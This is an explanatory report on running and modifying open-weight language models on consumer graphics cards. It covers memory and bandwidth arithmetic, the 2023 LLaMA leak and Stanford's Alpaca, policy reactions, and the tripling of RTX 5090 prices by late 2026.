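# Consumer GPUs and open-weight models: who can run and modify near-frontier AI at home

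## What it takes to run and change a model on your own machine

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which determine what text the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has the file and a computer with enough memory can run the model and change it.

Several developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. The most capable models at a given date, known as the frontier, have mostly been unpublished. Published models follow some months behind, and some of them fit on a graphics card made for gaming PCs. The owner of such a card can run a model without going through a company, and can retrain it to do things its developer trained it to refuse. Governments and AI companies disagree about whether anyone should limit this, and it is unclear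 how much anyone could.

### Open-weight and closed models

People reach a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface (API). Every request travels to the provider's servers and the answer comes back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Outsiders can run and alter the model, but they cannot rebuild it. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an organization concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.)

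A closed model runs on its provider's machines, so the provider can control how it is used. The provider can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. It can use classifiers, which are separate programs that check prompts and answers and block some of them. It can also ban a customer, fix a weakness for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public.

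Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave an output filter switched off, because the filter is a separate program that runs beside the model. For that reason, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves such filters out of its list of safeguards specific to open-weight models. A developer that finds a flaw can publish corrected weights, but as Tse and colleagues observe, the correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. The user of a local copy can also leave out the hidden marks that a provider can add on its own servers to identify AI-generated text or pictures. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date, but it cannot undo the release.

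A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards trained into its weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken or remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds these safeguards "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones, though it adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to try, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

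### Why people want private AI

Private AI here means running a model on hardware the user controls, so that no provider sees, limits or cuts off its use. The software is free and easy to install. Ollama, one of the most popular programs for this, downloads a model with a single command, according to StorageReview. LM Studio lets users do the same through an ordinary desktop window.

Companies and professionals most often cite confidentiality as their reason for running models locally. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested gaming cards as a replacement for cloud services in small and medium-sized firms, where sending customer data to an outside provider raises questions under European and American privacy law. Doctors and lawyers face tighter rules. European law restricts the transfer of health data out of the Union, and American Bar Association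 guidance requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidences into an AI tool that learns from its inputs. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running small models on laptops and phones, cites both as reasons to keep the work on a local machine.

Another reason to run a model locally is that a downloaded file stays the same. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that social scientists built on local open-weight models, partly because a provider may update a model without announcing it. An update halfway through a survey would give part of the sample a different interviewer, and nobody could tell what had changed. Providers also retire old models, whereas a local copy keeps working as long as its owner has a machine to run it on. AISI counts this permanence as a benefit of open weights, but worries about it when a model has dangerous skills.

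*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of posts on r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum for hobbyists who run models at home, found that they wanted control, privacy, offline access, low running costs and models without the usual refusals. One member had processed 8 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for $20 in electricity, and estimated that the cheapest API would have charged $400. The electricity cost works out to a quarter of a cent per million tokens, within the range of $0.001 to $0.04 that Knoop and Holtmann measured on their cards. Both figures leave out the price of the card. Forum members also complained that open models were harder to use and generally less capable than closed ones.

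Running a model locally does not by itself keep a prompt secret. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) traced a prompt through LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, the program that much home use relies on. It found that confidentiality depends on which model files the program will load, how long the prompt stays in memory, what the application writes to disk, and how well the server separates different programs that share it. An owner can address all of these, but has to know about them.

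### Capacity: what fits in memory

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so the risk of their misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models are easier to run, and how easy depends on memory.

A computer generates text quickly only if all the weights sit in fast memory. In most gaming PCs that is VRAM, the graphics card's own memory, which is much faster than the computer's main memory. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. A model with 27 billion weights therefore needs 54 GB, but the RTX 5090, the NVIDIA gaming card with the most memory, has 32 GB.

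Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, 27 billion weights would take about 13.5 GB, but real files are larger. *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, published by a volunteer under the name bartowski, offers more than two dozen versions of one such model, from 54.66 GB at 16 bits down to 9.39 GB at roughly 2. The recommended 4-bit version is 17.77 GB, or about 5.2 bits per weight. The extra space is taken up by scaling factors, which the software needs to turn the compressed numbers back into usable ones, and by parts of the model kept at higher precision. Some 4-bit versions are smaller, and 17 GB is a fair round figure. Bartowski advises choosing a file 1 to 2 GB smaller than the card's VRAM, so a file that size fits on a 24 GB card but not on a 16 GB one.

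The loss of quality at 4 bits is small. Knoop and Holtmann measured a loss of 2 to 4 percent with NVIDIA's 4-bit format, and a user who posted *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound* on NVIDIA's developer forum measured a drop of 0.57 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A stricter test measures how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that makes compressed models and training software, reports agreement of 92 to 97 percent at 4 bits and 82.5 percent for a 9 GB version at about 2 bits. A different token is not necessarily worse, but the 2-bit model has many chances to go wrong over an answer of several thousand tokens, and bartowski labels the smallest file "very low quality".

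The weights are only part of the load. As a model works through a conversation, the software keeps a record of every token so far, so that it need not process the whole text again for each new one. Engineers call this record the key-value cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

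where the first 2 covers a key and a value for each token and the last is the 2 bytes of a 16-bit number. The 27-billion-weight model above, Qwen3.8-27B, comes from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep a full record, with 4 key-value heads of dimension 256. That works out at 65,536 bytes per token, and at the model's standard maximum of 262,144 tokens (about one long novel) the cache takes 17.2 GB, as much as the compressed weights. Had all 64 layers kept a full record, it would take 69 GB.

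Weights and cache at those sizes take up more than 34 GB, which exceeds the RTX 5090's 32 GB. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves its size, and *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, a 4-bit version, does this to fit the full context on the card. Most conversations are far shorter, and at 16,000 tokens the cache needs only about 1 GB.

Some computers, including Apple's recent machines and NVIDIA's small desktop DGX Spark, have unified memory, a single pool shared by the processor and graphics chip instead of separate main memory and VRAM. CODE Magazine's *Why Local LLMs Matter* estimates that 64 GB of unified memory is enough to run a 27-billion-weight model comfortably at 8 bits, and that 128 GB is enough for some models of 80 billion weights or more. These computers run models more slowly, however.

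### Bandwidth: how fast it runs

A model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the weights. The arithmetic on each number is trivial by comparison, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Patel and Singh express the resulting limit as a simple division:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

According to NVIDIA's *New GeForce RTX 50 Series Graphics Cards & Laptops* (2025), the RTX 5090 moves 1,792 GB a second. Dividing that by 17 GB gives about 105 tokens a second. The table below repeats the calculation for NVIDIA's other gaming cards of that generation and for an ordinary computer's main memory, which moves about 50 GB a second according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). The smaller model is Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights and is stored in a 4-bit file of 4.9 GB.

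| Where the weights sit | Capacity | Bandwidth | Ceiling, 4.9 GB model | Ceiling, 17 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 366 tokens/s | 105 tokens/s |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | 196 tokens/s | does not fit |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 896 GB/s | 183 tokens/s | does not fit |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 137 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Ordinary main memory | varies | about 50 GB/s | 10 tokens/s | 3 tokens/s |

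Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* gives a rule of thumb that most people read five to ten tokens a second, so any of the cards is fast enough for chat if the model fits in its memory. Speed matters more when a model writes out long reasoning before answering, or works through a programming task on its own.

A model that does not quite fit in the graphics card's memory can be stored partly in main memory, but it will run much more slowly. Suppose that 11 GB of the 17 GB model is on an RTX 5070 and the other 6 GB is in main memory. For each token, reading the part on the card takes 16 milliseconds and reading the rest takes 120 milliseconds. The model can then generate at most about 7 tokens a second, compared with 40 if all of it fit on the card.

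In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits reached 82 percent of the ceiling on an L4, a modest data-center card. Engadget reports that Ollama measured 38 tokens a second on the DGX Spark for the 8-billion-weight Llama and 4.42 for a 70-billion-weight one, which is also consistent with the formula. If these were the usual 4-bit files, of 4.9 and about 43 GB, both speeds imply that the Spark was reading just under 200 GB a second. That is roughly a ninth of what the RTX 5090 can do, though the 5090 can't hold the larger model in its memory.

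Quantization should speed up a model by the same factor that it shrinks it, but the gain is often smaller in practice. When Unsloth went from 16 bits to 4 on a B200, one of NVIDIA's data-center chips, it measured a speedup of 1.5 times, compared with nearly four times according to the formula. Getting the full speedup requires software that streams the compressed weights efficiently on the particular chip.

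Generation can exceed the ceiling, because the formula assumes one token for each reading of the weights. A small "draft" model can guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. On an RTX 5090, *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* ran at 80.6 tokens a second alone and 155.8 with a draft model. Similarly, when a card serves many requests at once, one reading of the weights yields a token for each request. This lets a home card process billions of tokens for the price of a meal, but the cost per token is much higher for a single person typing questions.

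Long conversations slow generation, because the chip must read the cache as well as the weights for each token. With a full context stored at 8 bits, the RTX 5090 would have to read nearly 26 GB to generate each token with Qwen3.8-27B, and its maximum speed would fall from 105 tokens a second to 70.

### Mixture of experts

The models described so far are dense, meaning that they use every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. Engadget reports that the model is 14 GB and generates 205 tokens a second on an RTX 5090. A dense model of the same size could not exceed 128 tokens a second on that card.

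A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. Mixtral, an earlier model of this kind, uses 12.9 billion weights per token but stores 46.7 billion, and Patel and Singh list its full size at 16 bits as 93.4 GB. This design suits computers with plenty of slow memory, such as a Mac or a DGX Spark, better than a gaming card. Nearly all the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, and they are too large for any single card. Even at little more than 1 bit per weight, the 2.4-trillion-weight version of Qwen3.8 takes 397 GB, according to Unsloth.

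### Ways of changing a model

Once a copy of the model runs, its owner can start to change it. The methods below go roughly from cheapest to most expensive, but a small run of an expensive method can cost less than a large run of a cheap one.

1. Instructions: the user writes a standing text that the software places before every conversation, which costs nothing and leaves the weights as they were.
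2. An adapter: a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small add-on to the weights from example texts and leaves the original weights fixed.
3. Full fine-tuning: training continues on new examples and adjusts every weight, which takes several times the memory that running the model does.
4. Reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks many times over, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely.
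5. Distillation: the developer collects a large number of answers from another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar ones.
6. Training from scratch: the developer starts from random numbers and needs the data, the staff and the computing power to build the whole model.

Adapters are small enough to swap on a single copy of a model. Knoop and Holtmann loaded three of them onto one 8-billion-weight model, for customer support, technical drafting and structured data. The server picked one at random for each request, as if departments of a firm were sharing a single gaming card.

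Training a model from scratch takes far more computation than modifying one. Patel and Singh estimate the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which would take a single chip sustaining 100 trillion operations a second about 230 years. The 70-billion-weight version would take about 2,000 years. A developer that publishes weights gives away the result of that computation, so people who download them need only enough computing power to make their own changes.

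People who want a modified model don't have to modify one themselves, because others can publish the versions they have altered. Tse and colleagues warn that a single modification can therefore give many users access to a model with compromised safeguards.

Each method on the list therefore raises two questions. The first is what hardware, money and skill it takes, and whether a person at home has them. The second is which steps a law or technical lock can control. A developer decides whether to publish the model and what to train into the weights beforehand, a website hosts the files, a manufacturer designs and sells the chip, and someone then modifies the model, passes it on or uses it. Most of the steps after the download happen in a private home.

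## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week the weights had leaked, and anyone could download them. By the middle of March hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops, and a university team had retrained it for a few hundred dollars.

### The release to approved researchers

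Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in *Introducing LLaMA*, offering the model in four sizes with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The license allowed research but no commercial use. Academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories anywhere in the world could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Few researchers had the computers to train or run large models, and Meta argued that this held back work on bias, toxic output and false statements.

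Meta had designed LLaMA to need little computing power to run. The standard advice at the time was to choose the model size that gave the best result for a given amount of training compute, which for 10 billion weights meant training on about 200 billion tokens of text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, also considered the compute needed to run the model afterwards. They trained the 7-billion-weight version on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving at that point. A small model trained for longer could match a bigger one. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, on most tests. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-3 would need 350 GB of memory, while LLaMA 13B needs 26 GB.

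The largest LLaMA model came close to the frontier but didn't reach it. Touvron and colleagues found that it beat Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla on most common-sense tests but scored below both on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gave scores for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, a version of which ran ChatGPT.

| Model | Weights | MMLU score |
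|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 35.1% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9% |
| LLaMA 13B | 13 billion | 46.9% |
| LLaMA 33B | 33 billion | 57.8% |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 63.4% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 67.5% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 86.4% |

The developers of the other models in the table had kept the weights to themselves.

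### The leak

On Friday, March 3, a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone had proposed adding a link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The 4chan link led to a torrent, a file that people download in pieces from one another's computers. Anyone who downloads a torrent can also supply it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

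Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that the leak was the first time a major technology firm had lost control of a proprietary AI model in this way. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model yet available to the public. A Meta spokesperson told the site that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

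Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, similarly complained that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers kept to the license, and concluded that Meta would have done better to publish the model openly. Someone who wanted tighter control could accept the same complaint and conclude that Meta should not have sent out the files.

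### llama.cpp: LLaMA on ordinary computers

On March 10, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published *llama.cpp* (2023), a program for running the model. He wrote in its notes that the main goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization, and added: "This was hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly." The program shrank the smallest LLaMA from about 13.5 GB to 4 GB and produced a token every 55 milliseconds, or about 18 a second. It could not yet load the larger sizes, and the text typically got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens.

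In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Willison (2023) described running the 7-billion-weight model on a laptop that night and the 13-billion-weight one the next morning. Willison had expected to wait a few more years to run a model of GPT-3's class on a personal machine. On March 12 another user ran the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. The model and its cache took about 4.5 GB, so the Pi presumably had to read part of the file from storage for each token. LLaMA was running on a phone on March 13.

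The models people ran at home that week were well short of the frontier. LLaMA 7B scored only ten points above random guessing on MMLU, and LLaMA 13B performed about as well as a model from 2020. With Gerganov's compression, the 65-billion-parameter version would take about 40 GB, and he thought a MacBook with 64 GB could run it in theory.

Willison saw at once that a provider's controls "are gone" when a model runs on a private laptop, and he listed spam, romance scams and automated radicalization among the likely abuses.

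Gerganov's program did not include Meta's weights, and its instructions told users to obtain them. It later came to run many other models. By January 2026, 93,675 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the program, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. In February 2026, Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

### Alpaca: retraining LLaMA for under $600

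LLaMA was awkward to use because Meta had trained it only to continue a text. As Willison explained in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023), a user who wanted a poem about pandas had to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let the model continue, rather than ask for one. OpenAI had trained its own models further to follow instructions.

On March 13 a Stanford team did the same for LLaMA 7B in *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023). The team gave text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, 175 human-written instructions and answers as examples and had it write more. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers and cost less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100s, NVIDIA's data-center chips, and cost less than $100. This was distillation from OpenAI's model into Meta's.

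Those three hours on eight chips come to 24 chip-hours. According to Touvron and colleagues, Meta had spent 82,432 chip-hours training LLaMA 7B and 1,022,362 training the largest version. Stanford's bill works out to at most $4.17 per chip-hour, and at that price Meta's two training runs would have cost up to about $340,000 and $4.3 million. Anyone with the weights could avoid that expense. Meta had meant the weights for researchers such as those at Stanford, but the leak made them available to everyone else. In May, a method called QLoRA made retraining like Stanford's possible on a single graphics card.

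In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 89 times. This near tie is limited evidence that the models were equally capable, because the test used everyday instructions, such as writing emails and social media posts, and rewarded fluent, well-formed replies rather than factual knowledge. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 and wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. LLaMA 7B's score on MMLU was half that of GPT-3.5. Still, a cheap retraining run had clearly changed the model's behavior, even if it had not added to its knowledge.

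The team put a demonstration online, with a filter to block harmful content and a hidden statistical mark to identify text as Alpaca's. It soon took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said it had mostly served its purpose. Taori and colleagues understood that people could avoid the filter and the mark by training their own model. They had published the 52,000 examples and the code, so anyone with LLaMA and $100 could repeat the training even after the demonstration closed. They held back only the finished weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They argued that the recipe was so simple that the data and code added little risk once people knew it worked, and that other academics needed them to study the weaknesses of such models.

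### Takedown notices

On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice, through a contractor, against llama-dl, a repository that it said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. Other users had copied the repository, and the notice alleged that most of the copies infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Meta also asked Hugging Face to remove at least one page. In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face staff member osanseviero publicly passed on the request and invited both Meta and the page's owner to reply.

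GitHub and Hugging Face act on legal notices, but a torrent has no operator to receive one, and copies on people's disks are out of reach. To recall the weights, Meta would have had to find everyone who held them and get each person to delete them. It had no list of those people, and it could not discover them by watching for use because a running copy of LLaMA sends nothing back to Meta. One missed copy would be enough to start the distribution again. This is why people say that released weights cannot be recalled, no matter how good the law is or how quickly the developer acts.

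The notices may still have made the files a little harder to find for people who would not go looking for a torrent. The license also restrained people with something to lose. Stanford withheld Alpaca's weights, and Willison warned that nobody could legally build a commercial product on the leaked model. But the legal pressure fell mostly on people like these, who were the least likely to run a scam.

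### The senators' letter

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On June 6, 2023, they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help outside researchers find and fix weaknesses and could keep a few companies from dominating the field. But a company that runs its model centrally can respond to abuse, whereas LLaMA, they wrote, "will always be available to bad actors".

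The senators accused Meta of having "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" when it should have known that the model would spread. As an example of LLaMA's weak protections, they reported that it wrote a note from a stranger posing as someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to write. The comparison is accurate but a little unfair, since Meta had not trained LLaMA to follow instructions, let alone refuse them. Retraining of the kind Stanford had just done could also have removed any refusals trained into the weights.

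The senators' letter gave few examples of harm. It cited people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. It also attributed the closure of Alpaca's demonstration to incorrect and troubling answers, without mentioning that hosting costs were another reason. The senators' warnings about fraud and cybercrime were predictions. The letter is stronger evidence that Meta had lost control of the model than of any serious damage that resulted.

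Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" meant to intimidate open-source developers, according to *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. He argued that officials dislike open source because it is hard to control, and that some sellers of closed software want a competitor to disappear. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

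### Many recipients and few

Blumenthal and Hawley asked how many researchers Meta had approved. The number matters because vetting has to succeed with every recipient. If each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If vetting were so good that only one recipient in a thousand would leak the weights, the chance of a leak would be 1 percent with ten recipients, 63 percent with a thousand, and more than 99 percent with five thousand. These figures are made up, but they show why careful screening could not have prevented a leak at the scale Meta intended. By July 2023 the company had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA. It is unclear how many it had granted by March 3.

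The leak offers almost no evidence about whether developers can protect closed models from theft. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not sent their newest weights to outside researchers, so a thief would have had to break into the company's systems or recruit an employee. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. Either would have kept the weights under Meta's control, but it would also have ruled out some of the research that Meta wanted to encourage, since the senators themselves acknowledged that full access allows work that closed systems do not.

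### Meta's policy since the leak

In July 2023, Meta released the weights of its next model, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). The company had tested the chat versions for safety and it prohibited certain uses, but it no longer tried to choose who received the files. "We believe it's safer", it wrote, because developers could test the models and fix problems quickly as a community.

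Meta also had a commercial motive for releasing its models openly. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* reported in July 2024 that Meta, unlike Microsoft and Google, had no large cloud business through which to sell AI, and hoped instead to gain influence by having other companies build on its models. By then, people had downloaded Llama models 300 million times. Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and complained about the rules and fees Apple imposes on iPhone app developers.

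By July 2025 Zuckerberg had become more guarded, writing in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. On October 12, 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* presented the company's most capable models, which Meta offered through an API without releasing their weights. Three days later it released the weights of a less advanced model, Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta no longer tries to choose who may download the models it does publish.

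## The price of a gaming card: from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090

LLaMA's first home users mostly ran it on computers they already owned, but running a larger model at a good speed usually means buying a graphics card with a lot of memory. Although computing in general has become cheaper every year, NVIDIA's best gaming card cost about as much per gigabyte of memory in 2025 as in 2020, and more than three times as much by November 2026.

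### Three cards at launch

NVIDIA released the RTX 3090 in September 2020, the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and the RTX 5090 in January 2025, each as the top gaming card of a new generation. The table compares them at their launch prices, and the last column shows the 5090 at its Black Friday 2026 price. The 3090's price and bandwidth come from TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3090*, and the 32-bit speeds from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. NVIDIA's pages *GeForce RTX 30 Series Graphics Cards* and *GeForce RTX 5090* confirm the memory sizes of the 3090 and 5090.

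| | RTX 3090 (2020) | RTX 4090 (2022) | RTX 5090 (2025) | RTX 5090 (Nov 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,499 | $1,599 | $1,999 | $6,500 |
| VRAM | 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 936 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
| 32-bit operations per second | 35.6 trillion | 82.6 trillion | 104.8 trillion | 104.8 trillion |
| Advertised low-precision operations per second | 285 trillion | 1,321 trillion | 3,352 trillion | 3,352 trillion |
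| Dollars per GB of VRAM | 62 | 67 | 62 | 203 |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.62 GB/s | 0.63 GB/s | 0.90 GB/s | 0.28 GB/s |
| 32-bit operations per second per dollar | 24 billion | 52 billion | 52 billion | 16 billion |

The launch price per gigabyte of VRAM barely changed in the more than four years between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090. American consumer prices rose by about 22 percent over the same period, so VRAM became roughly 18 percent cheaper after inflation, a small drop for computer hardware.

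Memory bandwidth, which mostly determines how fast a model writes, improved more. It equals the width of the connection between the chip and its memory, in bits, times the number of bits each line carries per second, divided by 8 to give bytes. The 3090 has a 384-bit connection that carries 19.5 billion bits a second per line, which gives 936 GB/s. According to TechPowerUp, the 5090 has a 512-bit connection and newer GDDR7 memory that carries 28 billion bits a second per line, which gives 1,792 GB/s. At launch prices, the 5090 therefore offered 44 percent more bandwidth per dollar than the 3090.

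The advertised low-precision speed rose almost twelvefold from the 3090 to the 5090, but NVIDIA's figures are for 16-bit arithmetic on the 3090, 8-bit on the 4090 and 4-bit on the 5090. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell In-Depth* lists 4-bit arithmetic as new with the 5090's generation. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations each time the numbers halve in length, so the shorter numbers account for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 2.9 matches the rise in 32-bit speed. Faster arithmetic helps a card read long prompts, make images and train adapters, but it does little to speed up generating an answer for a single user.

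### Why long-run estimates look better

Estimates of GPU price-performance are usually based on arithmetic speed. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per second per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the figure for January 2025 would have been 3.3 times that for September 2020. Based on the launch prices above, it was 2.2 times as high, and all of the gain came with the 4090.

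NVIDIA's top gaming cards fell behind the trend even by the trend's own measure. The gap is larger for someone who wants to run a language model at home, because they are mainly buying memory, and memory per dollar did not follow the trend at all. An estimate based on launch prices also misses later price changes. At $6,500, the 5090 gives less arithmetic, bandwidth and memory per dollar than the 3090 did at launch.

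Developers have made models of a given size more capable, and quantization has shrunk the files to about a third of their original size, so the same ability takes less memory to run at home. But the price per gigabyte of memory on a 5090 has more than tripled since launch, which cancels the saving for anyone buying that card now.

### How the price tripled

A patient buyer could once find a 5090 for less than $2,000. Graphics cards overall were cheapest in November 2025 (TechSpot, 2026). By the end of that December, most 5090s cost between $2,500 and $3,500 (Kundu, 2025, *A $5,000 RTX 5090?*). In early 2026 they were listed on Amazon for $3,800 to $4,500, or around $125 per gigabyte of memory (Windows Central, 2026). The price was $4,288 at the start of August (Bendle, 2026, *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*). On November 15, the cheapest of the 21 versions in stock at Newegg cost $6,599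 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). The Black Friday price was $6,499.99 (TechRadar, 2026, *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals*).

Smaller cards went up too, though less steadily, and some became slightly cheaper in the first half of 2026. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported on November 2 that prices had then risen 35 percent in three months. TechSpot tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, and American prices are not always typical. The RTX 5050, NVIDIA's cheapest card of this generation, was 68 percent above its launch price in the United States and 41 percent above it on average across the ten countries.

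The rise began in data centers, where AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked close to the processor. The main manufacturers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, prioritize HBM and server memory because they earn more from them than from memory for home computers. HBM also uses more factory capacity than ordinary memory (DRAM), according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026). Windows Central reports that AI firms have been buying DRAM years in advance.

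TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory and flash storage will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It expects their total capital spending to grow by half between those years. These figures imply that spending on memory and storage will more than double while spending on everything else falls by about a tenth. Much of this shift would reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

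The contract price of a standard 2 GB memory chip for PCs rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, Sözcü reports. TeamGroup, a Taiwanese company best known for selling memory to PC builders, got 64.6 percent of its revenue from corporate customers in the first nine months of 2026, up from 24.6 percent a year earlier.

NVIDIA purportedly divides the memory it can buy among its products according to how much they earn per gigabyte, an earlier version of Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) reported. That would favor the most expensive gaming cards over the cheap ones, and professional cards over both. The price of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, had risen more than 50 percent to $13,250 by early 2026, according to a headline from Wccftech (2026). Even before that rise, the card brought in up to $92 per gigabyte, compared with $62 for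 a 5090 at launch. NVIDIA was also rumored to be planning to cut production of gaming cards by as much as 40 percent in early 2026. The company told Gizmodo that memory supply was "constrained" but that it would continue to ship every model.

Most buyers get their cards from companies such as Asus, Gigabyte and Zotac, which build them around NVIDIA's chips. Gizmodo's *Doom Has Come for Nvidia's Graphics Cards, After All* relayed a report that NVIDIA had ended a cashback program that helped these companies pay for components. Zotac's Korean branch warned that the situation threatened the existence of card makers and distributors. Asus and Gigabyte raised prices in January and again later in the year, according to The Next Web's *GPU prices are approaching 2.5x their launch cost* (2026). The second increase added about $210 to the RTX 5080 and $592 to $666 to a version of the 5090 made for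 China. Asus refused to supply a 5090 that a customer had already ordered for $4,429, and the same card then went on sale for $4,982.

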